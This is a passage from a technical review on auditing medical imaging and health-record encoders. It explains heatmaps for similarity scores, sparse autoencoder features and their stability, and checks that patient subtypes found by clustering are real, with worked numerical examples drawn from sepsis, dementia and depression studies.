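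If accuracy falls after a trait such as age is erased from the embeddings, the auditor repeats the comparison at another hospital. A loss only at the first hospital suggests that the model had been using the trait as a shortcut. If accuracy falls at both, the auditor can add the patient's recorded age as a separate input to the model with erased embeddings. If accuracy then recovers, age itself was the useful information, and the hospital can decide whether the model should use it. If accuracy stays low, the eraser probably removed signs of disease that lay in the same direction as age.

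## Explaining individual similarities and learned features

A probe can find only properties the auditor has thought to label. For example, an auditor would train a probe to detect lettering on X-rays only if they already suspected that the lettering mattered. Explanation methods trace something the model produced back to the parts of the image it depended on, so they can reveal cues that nobody had listed.

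### Why an encoder has no heatmap of its own

An ordinary heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a score. For the pneumothorax flag, the score is $w \cdot z + b$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a common method, starts with this score at the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and one of its two inputs contributed twice as much as the other, the inputs receive 4 and 2. At the input layer, every pixel has a share of the score.

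An encoder alone outputs an embedding of 768 numbers and no score. The individual numbers are poor targets for heatmaps because rotating the embeddings would change them all without changing the training loss, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful. The dot product of two embeddings is a better target because it is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, and clustering and image retrieval depend on it directly.

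### Dividing a similarity among pairs of patches

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP for this purpose. The idea is easiest to see with a linear encoder, $z = Wx$, where $x_i$ is the content of patch $i$ and $W_i$ is the column of weights that multiplies it. The similarity of two films is then

$$y = (Wx)\cdot(Wx') = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'} (W_i \cdot W_{i'})\, x_i\, x'_{i'}.$$

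Each term corresponds to a pair of patches, one from each film. The term is large if both patches are strongly present and the encoder responds to them in the same way.

Suppose each film has two patches, lung and lettering, with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The patch values are 1 and 1 in the first film and 0.5 and 1 in the second. The films' embeddings are therefore $(2, 2)$ and $(1.5, 2)$, and their similarity is 7, which divides as follows.

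| | Lung, second film | Lettering, second film |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, first film | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lettering, first film | 0.5 | 5 |

Five of the seven units come from matching lettering in one film with lettering in the other. A heatmap of either film alone couldn't reveal this, because it wouldn't show what each patch had matched.

For a deep network, LRP takes the place of the columns. Let $R_{im}$ be the share of embedding number $m$ that LRP assigns to patch $i$ of the first film, and $R'_{i'm}$ the same for the second. If the shares add up to the number they came from, then

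$$y = \sum_m z_m z'_m = \sum_m \Big(\sum_i R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'} R'_{i'm}\Big) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'} \underbrace{\sum_m R_{im} R'_{i'm}}_{\text{share of the pair } (i,\,i')}.$$

BiLRP runs LRP once for each number in each film's embedding, then multiplies and adds the results. Eberle and colleagues also derived this formula by approximating the network one layer at a time. They proved that the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity in networks of simple rectifier units without offsets. Most real networks have offsets, so an auditor should check how much the sum differs from the true similarity.

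With 768 numbers per embedding, explaining the similarity of one pair of films takes 1,536 LRP runs. Eberle and colleagues reduced the work by projecting their embeddings onto 100 random directions. The output is also large because it covers every pairing of a pixel in one film with a pixel in the other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so two such images give about 2.5 billion pairs. Grouping pixels into blocks of 8 by 8 reduces this to 614,656 pairs, and the usual picture draws lines for only the strongest. RAD-DINO also needs adapted LRP rules because it is a transformer.

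### The COVID-19 classifier, film by film

The COVID-19 experiment from the first section, published in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), used BiLRP. According to the preprint, the data comprised 342 positive and 193 negative films from the COVID-19 collection and 2,597 negatives from the NIH. Splitting them by patient gave 2,992 training films and a test set of 70 positives and 70 negatives.

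The linear classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the COVID-19 collection alone.

| Negative test films | Number | Called positive | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| COVID-19 collection | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Both | 70 | 10 | 14% |

The 14% false positive rate reflects the mix of films in the test set more than the classifier. In the full merged collection, NIH negatives outnumber the others by more than 13 to 1. A test set with that mix would have shown a false positive rate of about 3%, but a hospital whose films resembled the COVID-19 collection would still have seen 40%. That 40% is based on only 25 films, so the true rate for that source could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to produce ten errors in one source and none in the other.

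BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive films to text printed on both. This matters for the classifier because a linear classifier of this type can be rewritten in terms of similarities:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, (z_i \cdot z) + \theta,$$

where $z_i$ are the embeddings of training films and $\alpha_i$ their learned weights. Anything that makes a new film resemble the positive training films raises its score, lettering included.

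Kauffmann and colleagues then drew ordinary LRP heatmaps of the classifier, which does output a score. Evidence both for and against COVID-19 lay largely on printed annotations, with the evidence against it on marks in the upper right corner. The NIH films carry fairly uniform marks and make up most of the negatives, so the researchers think the classifier had learned to treat those marks as a sign that a film is negative. It misclassified many negative films from the other collection, which lack the marks, as positive.

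PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP with further training on radiology images and captions. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* attributes the reliance on text to CLIP itself and calls such models a "single point of failure". Analysing the similarities required neither disease labels nor the source of each film, which is an advantage over splitting the errors by source, but a person still had to recognise the lettering. The study shows selected pairs, and a hospital would do better to draw a few hundred pairs at random and report what share of the similarity falls on lettering in each. The preprint also gives no scores for films with the text painted out, which would have been the most direct check.

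### When better images make a detector worse

The hospital's pneumothorax flag needs a separate check that refuses skulls and other unsuitable images. One way to build it is an anomaly detector, which learns only from normal examples. Here the score to explain is a distance. The simple detector that Kauffmann and colleagues call D2Neighbors uses

$$o(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2,$$

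roughly the squared distance from an image to its closest matches among the normal training images $u_j$.

They tested it on photographs of factory products, some with defects, and kept the five of 15 product categories in which it already worked well. To see what kind of detail the score depended on, they added a step that converts each image into frequencies and back. This step leaves the output unchanged but lets LRP assign shares of the score to broad shapes and fine detail separately. Much of the score came from fine detail across the whole picture, such as the texture of wood or of the surface under a capsule, as well as from the defects.

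The researchers then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths out this grain, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. For example, if grain adds 30 to every score, a defect adds 25 and the alarm sounds at 50, a defective product scores 55 and sets off the alarm. If the new software cuts the grain's contribution to 10, the same product scores 35 and passes. A hospital that buys a less noisy scanner could disable its own safety check in the same way.

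Their repair was to blur every image before training and use. The F-scores below are averages over the five categories.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Blurred, old | Blurred, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors with absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore, which uses a pretrained network | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

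To reduce CLIP's reliance on logos in the truck photographs, researchers removed the feature maps, or parts of an early layer, that responded most to text. Removing one raised accuracy on the photographs with a pasted logo from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing ten raised it to 85.0%, the same as on the original photographs, but removing twenty lowered both accuracies to 81.2%.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested these repairs on everyday and industrial photographs, not on PubMedCLIP, so either repair may not work for that model. Blurring, for example, could remove the edge of a collapsed lung, which is often a thin line.

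### Sparse autoencoders

BiLRP explains one pair at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a single list of features for a whole collection, which people can inspect once and use for every image. It takes an embedding $z$ and computes

$$h = \max\big(0,\; W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b_d.$$

The list $h$ is longer than the embedding but mostly zeros, and $\hat z$ is an attempt to rebuild the embedding from it. Each column $d_j$ of $W_d$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds when it is active. Training lowers

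$$L = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. The encoder itself stays frozen.

The second term favors particular directions. Two features along the axes can rebuild a two-dimensional embedding at $(0.71, 0.71)$ with activations of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.42. One feature that points straight at the embedding needs an activation of 1, for a penalty of 1. If the embeddings of many films lie in that direction, training will tend to give it a feature of its own. *TopK* versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

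For a linear model such as the pneumothorax flag, the features divide the score exactly:

$$w \cdot z + b = (b + w \cdot b_d) + \sum_j h_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot (z - \hat z).$$

If a feature that responds to chest drains contributes 1.5 to a score of 2.0, the flag mostly reflects the treatment. The last term is the part of the score that the features don't account for. Auditors should always report it, because when it is large, the explanation leaves out much of what produced the flag.

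*MedSAE* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from MedCLIP, the chest X-ray encoder. The learned features have no names, so it used a medical language model, MedGemma, to describe what each one responded to. The description with the best detection accuracy, 0.82, was of severe pulmonary oedema with air trapping and air under the skin. These are three different findings, so even the best-scoring feature may not represent a single finding. Another feature was described as a normal chest X-ray, with an accuracy of 0.72.

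### A random network as a control

The largest test of this kind on scans is *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* by Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026). They cut 1,844 CT and MRI scans from ten institutions into 909,873 two-dimensional images and kept three institutions for testing. They trained sparse autoencoders on representations from two encoders, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. As a control, they used an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

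| Encoder | Variance of the embeddings rebuilt | AUROC on anatomical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 89% to 94% | 0.907 from full embeddings |
| DINOv3 | 65% to 84% | 0.912 from full embeddings |
| Random weights | 59% to 92% | 0.606 to 0.651 from sparse features |

The ranges cover 32 settings of the autoencoder. At its best settings for the random network, the autoencoder reconstructed that network's embeddings more accurately than it reconstructed DINOv3's at any setting, though the random network's embeddings were of little use for recognising anatomy. A developer who reports that a sparse autoencoder reproduces 90% of an embedding has therefore not shown whether its features mean anything.

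With ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its full embedding's AUROC and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. These percentages overstate how much performance remains, because guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and would already count as 55%. Ten BiomedParse features reach an AUROC of about 0.80, which is 73% of the distance from guessing to the full embedding, compared with 61% for DINOv3.

MedGemma wrote descriptions for the 100 features of each encoder that responded most consistently to the same organs. A separate run of the same model was then given the images behind each description and ranked five candidate descriptions. It ranked the right one first for 83 of DINOv3's 100 features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance. However, these were the same images used to write the description, and the four wrong candidates described other features, presumably often for other body parts.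 The test shows that a description fits the images that activate a feature most, but it doesn't show whether the feature also activates on other images or responds to everything the description covers.

The collection also covers only normal anatomy, and no clinicians judged the features. The study therefore supports the claim that encoders learn anatomy and scan type without labels, and that sparse features can expose this, but it offers little to a hospital that wants a feature for a small pneumothorax. Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step. They also tried a text query for an abdominal CT of an elderly patient. DINOv3's features found the right anatomy, while BiomedParse's returned chest images. Matching the patient's age remained unsolved.

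### Masking the features that identify a scanner

If some sparse features encode the scanner and others encode the disease, a developer could switch off the scanner features. Witte and colleagues tried this in EXPOSE, using 24,588 images of small tissue samples from men who had undergone prostate cancer surgery. For 8,141 of the samples, they had scans from two machines, so each pair of images showed the same tissue and differed only in the scan.

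They rewrote each 768-number embedding as 3,840 sparse features and trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. They then zeroed the features with the largest weights towards the second scanner and trained another linear classifier to predict relapse within five years, using only images from the first scanner. The unfamiliar conditions were samples from another part of the prostate, thinner and thicker slices, and slides left in the stain for much longer. The table gives AUROC for relapse.

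| Test images | Plain embeddings | Sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two familiar scanners | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Other part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the four unfamiliar conditions | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

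On the familiar scanners, most of the gain came from the sparse features. Masking 256 of them added about 0.003, which is within the variation between training runs. In the unfamiliar conditions, masking 256 features did slightly worse than the plain embeddings. The average there beat the plain embeddings only when the researchers masked 3,000 features or more. It was highest at 3,500, but performance on thin slices still fell by about 0.02.

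The choice to mask 3,500 features is a problem because validation on the familiar scanners favored masking 256. The 3,500 setting stands out only in the results for the unfamiliar conditions, which a hospital wouldn't have in advance. It is also hard to describe this setting as removing the scanner's influence. The ranking runs from features most typical of the second scanner to those most typical of the first, so the 340 that remain are the ones most typical of the first. A classifier with 340 inputs may just overfit less than one with 3,840. Masking 3,500 features at random would test that explanation, but Witte and colleagues report random masking only for their robustness index, where it had much less effect than masking by scanner weight until the number of masked features became large.

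The experiment gives some evidence that scanner and relapse information are partly separate. The features with large weights for relapse mostly had small weights for the scanner. Many of the scanner features responded to the same tissue in both scans but with different strength, and some responded to the background. Switching off a tissue-responsive feature removes some tissue information along with the scanner information.

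### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model depended on. A picture can look convincing without being faithful. Requiring the shares to add up to the similarity doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since dividing the similarity equally among all pairs would also meet that requirement.

BiLRP has been tested on a network whose correct explanation is known. Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between the digits of two random six-digit sequences. It learned the task almost perfectly, so an explanation should attribute its output only to the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to this than three simpler methods, one of which did not distinguish matching digits from the rest. BiLRP's accuracy depended on a setting that gives extra weight to positive connections, and the best value was small but not zero. This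 setting can't be tuned the same way on X-rays, because the correct explanation is unknown. Kauffmann and colleagues used the software's defaults. An auditor can repeat the explanation with several values and distrust any part that appears with only some of them.

On real films the auditor can measure a pair's contribution directly, by covering things up. Let $y$ be the similarity of two films, $y_1$ the similarity after covering the lettering on the first, $y_2$ after covering it on the second, and $y_{12}$ after covering both. The part that depends on both pieces of lettering together is

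$$y - y_1 - y_2 + y_{12}.$$

For the linear encoder above, this calculation gives exactly the share of the similarity that BiLRP assigns to the pair. The similarity is 7 with both films intact, 1.5 without the lettering on the first, 1 without the lettering on the second, and 0.5 without either, so the pair's share is $7 - 1.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 5$. In a deep network the two results will differ somewhat, but if BiLRP assigns most of the similarity to the lettering and covering the lettering does not change the similarity, the explanation is wrong.

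Covering patches creates images unlike any in the encoder's training data, which alone may change the similarity. The auditor should fill the gap with nearby background and cover patches of the same size elsewhere for comparison. Pasting in a cue, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the truck logo, adds a feature instead of removing one, but it can also create unfamiliar images. Another control is to replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it reflects edges in the image rather than anything the network learned.

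An explanation can also become more credible by correctly predicting a measurable result. In a network trained on everyday photographs, BiLRP showed that the last layer compared faces using little more than the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer used more of the face. Eberle and colleagues concluded that the last layer would be poor at telling people apart. On a dataset of 605 people, classifiers built on the last layer were right 19% of the time, compared with 62% for those built on the earlier layer.

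### Do the features survive retraining?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and its counterpart's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared. Many of the others had clear descriptions, so a clear description doesn't mean that a second run would find the same feature. Autoencoders trained with the penalty used in EXPOSE were more stable than *TopK* ones.

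Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features recurred in either nearly all runs or almost none. The stable features contributed most to the language model's predictions, and switching off a set of them did more damage than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to occupy the same region of the embedding space in every run, but each run divided that region along different axes. An auditor can therefore trust the region but not the label given to any single axis.

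Both studies concern language models, and the figures for medical encoders could be quite different. Testing this takes little compute once the embeddings are saved. The auditor trains, say, 20 autoencoders with different random starts and counts how many of them contain each important feature. If the chest-drain feature appears in 19 of the 20, the auditor can name it in the report. If it appears in only three, the auditor can look for a group of features that covers the same region, switch off the whole group in each run, and see whether the pneumothorax flag changes by a similar amount. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most, and these reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

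### What else a named feature contains

The penalty on activity can also split a medical concept in an unhelpful way. Suppose two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, represent pneumothorax and a chest drain. A film with both needs two active features, for a total penalty of 2. A single combined feature, pointing between them, can reconstruct the same embedding with an activation and penalty of 1.41. If such films are common, training may create the combined feature, and the pneumothorax feature will then stay inactive on every film with a drain. Researchers call this absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe a language example in which a feature for words starting with L is inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

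The films that most strongly activate the pneumothorax feature show untreated patients, so an auditor who looked only at those would conclude that the drain played no part. To catch this error, the auditor can measure how often the feature is active in films with a confirmed pneumothorax, separately for those with and without a drain. A large gap means that part of the concept is represented elsewhere in the model. Among films in which the feature is active, the auditor can also check whether its strength predicts the scanner or the hospital.

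Some content may have no feature. In the PadChest training split described earlier, about 0.36% of films show pneumothorax. If the disease shifts an embedding by the typical distance between a film and the average film, an autoencoder that ignored the shift would lose only about 0.36% of the variance, too little to notice in a reconstruction score of 94%. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this kind of loss with artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Four designs each reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost always the most frequent ones. For a rare finding, the auditor should train a probe on the remainder $z - \hat z$. If the probe detects pneumothorax there, the list of features is missing information the flag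 could depend on.

Korznikov and colleagues also raised a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find the right features. They trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping each feature's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. Automatic descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 under normal training, and the features worked about as well for changing the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Wesp and colleagues randomised the encoder instead, so their control shows that the encoder had learned something, but not that the autoencoder found the right features in it. An audit needs both controls. However, the constrained features could still move somewhat, so they were not purely random, and a feature can help find suspicious films even if it isn't one of the model's own building blocks.

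A stricter test of a feature's name needs evidence from outside the model. Radiologists could read the proposed description, look at new films drawn from the whole range of activations, including zero, and predict which ones activate the feature. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that pathologists have already interpreted sparse features to audit and steer Virchow2. The benchmark looks for sparse features that track cell identity, using tissue sections with both images and measured gene activity. These measurements can show that a feature named after a type of immune cell is misnamed, even if a language model approved the name.

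## Checking patient groups discovered without labels

Researchers also cluster embeddings to look for new types of patient. Clustering puts every patient into a latent category, and the researchers present these categories as subtypes of a disease. A patient's subtype could one day determine whether they receive a drug, so an auditor has to check whether the same groups would form among other patients and whether the groups are related to the disease.

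### From embeddings to groups

Clustering requires a measure of distance, a method for forming groups and a number of groups, and each choice can change the result. Suppose three patients have the embeddings (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1). The first patient is closer to the third than to the second in straight-line distance, at 1 unit versus 2. But the first and second are identical when compared by angle, because their embeddings point in the same direction. If embeddings grow longer as patients accumulate illnesses, clustering by straight-line distance will group patients partly by how many illnesses they have, while clustering by angle is unaffected by length.

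K-means, the most common method, starts with $K$ randomly placed centres. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats. This lowers

$$\sum_i \min_k \lVert z_i - c_k \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is a patient's embedding and $c_k$ a centre. Other methods merge the most similar patients step by step (hierarchical clustering) or fit several overlapping bell curves (Gaussian mixtures).

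The smallest possible sum falls as $K$ grows and reaches zero when every patient has their own centre, so researchers need another rule for choosing $K$, such as prediction strength. They split the patients in half, cluster each half separately, and then assign each patient in the second half to the nearest of the first half's centres. For each of the second half's original groups, they calculate the share of patient pairs that this assignment keeps together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares.

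Some deep methods learn the embedding and the groups together. Deep Embedded Clustering, an early example, assigns provisional groups, adjusts the network to tighten them, and repeats. Contrastive Clustering trains a network to assign similar embeddings and the same group to two altered views of an image. It is the main target in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* by Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026).

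Tightening clusters can create a gap between groups that wasn't in the original data. For example, if two nearly identical patients have the values 0.1 and −0.1, and their nearest centres are at 0.8 and −0.8, moving each patient halfway to their centre gives 0.45 and −0.45. The distance between them grows from 0.2 to 0.9. Well-separated groups in a plot of such an embedding are therefore weak evidence that the patients were separate before tightening.

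### Groups in a cloud without gaps

K-means returns $K$ groups even when the data contain no distinct groups. Suppose patients differ only in one measurement, which follows a standard normal distribution. With $K = 2$, the method splits the distribution in the middle and places the centres at $\pm\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about ±0.80. The two groups account for $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance, although there is no gap between them. If the measurement tracks severity, the groups will also differ in mortality, and in a large sample the difference will be highly statistically significant.

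*M3C* tests this problem on simulated data with no groups. One method tested was consensus clustering, which clusters many random subsets and records how often each pair of patients is put in the same group. Its standard scoring method indicated ten groups, the largest number tried. A related method based on matrix factorisation indicated two.

*Uncovering Phenotypes in Sensorineural Hearing Loss*, a systematic review, found that two of seven clustering studies did not validate their groups at all, and only two applied their model to more than one dataset.

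### The adjusted Rand index

Two clusterings may number their groups differently, so the adjusted Rand index compares pairs of patients instead of labels. Let $a$ be the number of pairs that are together in both clusterings, $r$ and $s$ the numbers together in each one, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Chance alone would put $E = rs/N$ pairs together in both, and

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{a - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(r+s) - E}.$$

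Suppose eight patients form the groups {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. In a second run, patients 4 and 5 change places. There are 28 pairs, and each run puts 12 of them together. Only six pairs are together in both runs, three among patients 1, 2 and 3 and three among 6, 7 and 8. Chance would give 144 / 28 = 5.14, so

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{6 - 5.14}{12 - 5.14} = 0.125.$$

Six of the eight patients, or 75%, kept their group. This share is much higher than the index of 0.125, but with two groups it can't fall below 50%, because the labels can be swapped to get the better match. For two large groups of equal size, the index is close to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share who keep their group. A share of 75% gives an index of about 0.25, and 90% gives about 0.64.

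### The checks in order

An auditor first runs the whole grouping procedure on simulated patients who have no distinct groups, for example 100 datasets drawn from a single multidimensional bell curve with the same averages and correlations as the real embeddings. If the real groups are no better separated than the simulated ones, the claim of distinct types has no support. Better separation doesn't prove the claim, because a single skewed or curved cloud of patients also differs from a bell curve. In *MorphoITH*, Nielsen, Manoochehri and colleagues (2025) used a similar control inside kidney tumours. They checked whether regions found with a self-supervised encoder followed genetic boundaries more closely than randomly drawn regions did.

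Next the auditor repeats the clustering on random subsets of patients and from new random starts. *Personality Heterogeneity Shapes the Neural Organization of Conditioned Threat Learning* gives a typical procedure, with 50 subsets of 80% of the participants, 100 random starts and repeated split-half checks. High agreement between runs doesn't rule out that patients vary continuously, with no gaps between groups. If the data are continuous but stretched in one direction, k-means still splits them across the middle every time, and the split moves less as the sample grows.

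Changing the encoder and the clustering method is a harder test. *Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* reports five groups of patients with dangerous pressure in a limb's muscles. The median index was 0.766 across random subsets, but it was 0.003 when the groups were compared with hierarchical clustering of the same patients. It was 0.203 when the researchers left out three early treatments (transfusion, steroids and fluids). They call the groups exploratory.

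The next check is for hospital and care-process effects. The auditor computes the index between the groups and the hospitals, which showed that Phikon-v2's clusters in the PathoROB data reflected hospital differences. For records, the auditor can also remove every test result and cluster patients using only which tests doctors ordered, when they ordered them, and how often each patient attended. If this reproduces the groups, the results were not needed to form them. Researchers can prevent part of the problem by choosing inputs carefully. *Predictive performance of the SOFA 2.0 score for in-hospital mortality*, a study of 292 heat-stroke patients, excluded outcomes, severity scores and treatments from the clustering.

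Replicating patient groups in another hospital requires clustering that hospital's patients from scratch. Assigning them to the published cluster centres always succeeds, even if the groups don't exist there, because every patient is nearest to some centre.

The last check is whether the groups add anything to what doctors already know. The auditor fits one model that predicts the outcome from age, severity and existing conditions, fits a second that also uses the group labels, and compares their predictions on new patients. A claim about treatment needs more evidence, ideally a randomised trial in which the treatment's effect differs between groups. *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* examined 543 patients from such a trial, grouped by a statistical method that did not use deep learning. In the smaller group, 58% died under an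 intensive early protocol and 23% under usual care, while the larger group showed no such harm. But the smaller group had only 66 patients, and the test for a difference in effect between the groups gave a p-value of 0.05.

### The sepsis phenotypes of 2019

The best-known clinical subtypes discovered without labels came from consensus k-means clustering, not deep learning. In 2019, Seymour and colleagues applied this method to 29 routine measurements, such as blood pressure and creatinine, from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to the review *Sepsis subphenotypes*, they derived four groups from 20,189 patients at 12 hospitals. Mortality was 2% in the alpha group, 5% in beta, 15% in gamma and 32% in delta.

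In an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine* (2020), Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues assigned each of 549 new patients to the group with the nearest published centre. All four groups contained patients, but this was bound to happen with so many.

Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, ran the stricter test on 48,246 patient encounters in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They repeated the 2019 method at each site, again with four groups, and compared these groups with those obtained by assigning the same patients to the 2019 cluster centres. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.21 in Stockholm, 0.26 in Oxford and 0.27 in Oslo. The European sites did not consistently agree with each other either. For Stockholm's patients, the index was 0.57 between Stockholm's and Oxford's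 groupings and 0.32 between Stockholm's and Oslo's.

The 2019 groups still differed in mortality. In Stockholm the rates were 5%, 13%, 19% and 33%, in the original order. Yoon and colleagues expect any method of dividing such patients to produce groups with different death rates, as the bell-curve example suggests. Someone who looked only at mortality would have called this a successful replication.

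Some of the disagreement may come from the data. All three sites used total neutrophils in place of immature ones, and Oslo lacked three variables. In the 2019 data, 12 of the 29 variables were missing for more than half the patients, which means many of the values used to form the original groups were estimates.

### Alzheimer's and Parkinson's subtypes from records

In *Subtyping Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, Lian, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the records of 113,545 British patients with Alzheimer's disease and 45,825 with Parkinson's. They trained a transformer on the patients' records from before diagnosis, first to fill in hidden encounters and then to match two stretches of the same person's record. They applied k-means to the embeddings and chose the largest number of groups with a prediction strength of at least 0.95,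 which was five for each disease.

To test the groups, the researchers held back a fifth of the general practices and used about 3,700 patients per disease from UK Biobank. The main profiles were similar in both datasets, where the first group had few other illnesses and the fourth was mostly diabetic. But mortality was highest in the fifth Alzheimer's group in the main data and in the fourth in UK Biobank. In the main data, 20% of the fifth group had a code for late-stage syphilis, which was absent from that group's profile in UK Biobank. That rate is hard to believe for elderly British patients and more likely reflects a quirk of coding.

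The groups predicted death after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation, year, frequency of visits and recent illnesses. For Parkinson's, they no longer predicted hospital admission.

The study does not establish whether these groups are subtypes of dementia and Parkinson's. Clustering produced nearly the same five profiles in both diseases, including one dominated by high blood pressure, one by diabetes and one by depression and anxiety. It might produce them in older people with neither disease too, a comparison Lian and colleagues list as future work. Prediction strength can't answer the question, because in a sample this large k-means may divide patients consistently even if they vary continuously and form no separate groups.

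### Depression subtypes from brain scans

In *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed resting brain activity in 1,590 patients with depression and 1,308 healthy people. Their autoencoder splits each scan's embedding into features that both populations share and features specific to patients. K-means clustering on the patient-specific features divided the patients into groups of 802 and 788. The first group had higher activity than healthy people in several brain networks, and the second had lower activity. K-means would also produce two halves on opposite sides of normal if the patients varied along a continuum with no distinct subtypes.

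The groups passed the easier stability checks. Hierarchical clustering of the same features moved fewer than 1% of patients to a different group. Under resampling, the index was 0.89 higher than a rival method's, so it must have been about 0.9 or higher. But when the researchers deleted one region behind the forehead from the scans and reran the whole procedure, the index between old and new groups fell to 0.008, which for two equal groups means that about 54% of patients kept their group. Deleting each of three other regions gave 0.13 to 0.34. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first region is decisive. Deleting regions of the same size elsewhere in the brain would show whether the groups remain stable under any change to the input.

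The evidence that the patient groups replicate is also mixed. An analysis of 1,248 other patients again favoured two groups. The first group had raised activity in parts of the occipital and temporal lobes in the original data, but its counterpart in the new data had lowered activity there.

The first group responded better to treatment in several datasets. In one, 92.0% of the first group responded to medication, compared with 74.3% of the second. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 11.48, with p below 0.001. That value would be correct for two groups of 100 patients with 92 and 74 responders, but the dataset had only 60 treated patients. The percentages match 23 of 25 patients and 26 of 35, which give a chi-squared value of 3.06 and a p-value of about 0.08. Symptom scores also improved more in the first group in three other datasets, which had 26 to 73 patients.

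Patients in the first group had been ill for less time, as had patients who responded to treatment, so duration of illness may explain part of the gap. The first group also did better with both drugs and magnetic brain stimulation, so knowing a patient's group is little help in choosing between them.

### Who was tested and who was treated

A patient's record shows what doctors did as well as what was wrong with the patient. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the presence of a result is a sign of severity. *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation*, a study of sepsis groups, used a neural network that takes into account whether each value was measured or filled in. This can reduce errors from filling gaps with averages, but it also gives the network direct information about who was tested. In the study, 48% of patients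 changed group within six hours of arrival. When patients change group that quickly, the groups may reflect how far the illness had progressed, or how soon the patient came in, more than a type of sepsis.

Lian and colleagues found that the general practice accounted for about 1% of the variation in group membership. This is reassuring because a practice's coding habits could have helped the network match two stretches of one record. The groups did differ in how often patients visited, and the researchers accept that uneven detection of disease may remain.

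In the depression study, the autoencoder's design may have allowed treatment effects into the patient-specific features. Antidepressants affect the patients and not the healthy controls, so any effect they have on the brain counts as patient-specific. Zheng and colleagues measured how closely similarity in patients' features matched similarity in their clinical traits. The patient-specific features scored about 0.14 higher than the shared ones for medication status, but only 0.006 higher for symptom severity. They report that their groups held up when they examined medication, but they knew only whether a patient took any, not which drug, how much or for how long.

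### Must a category match a diagnosis?

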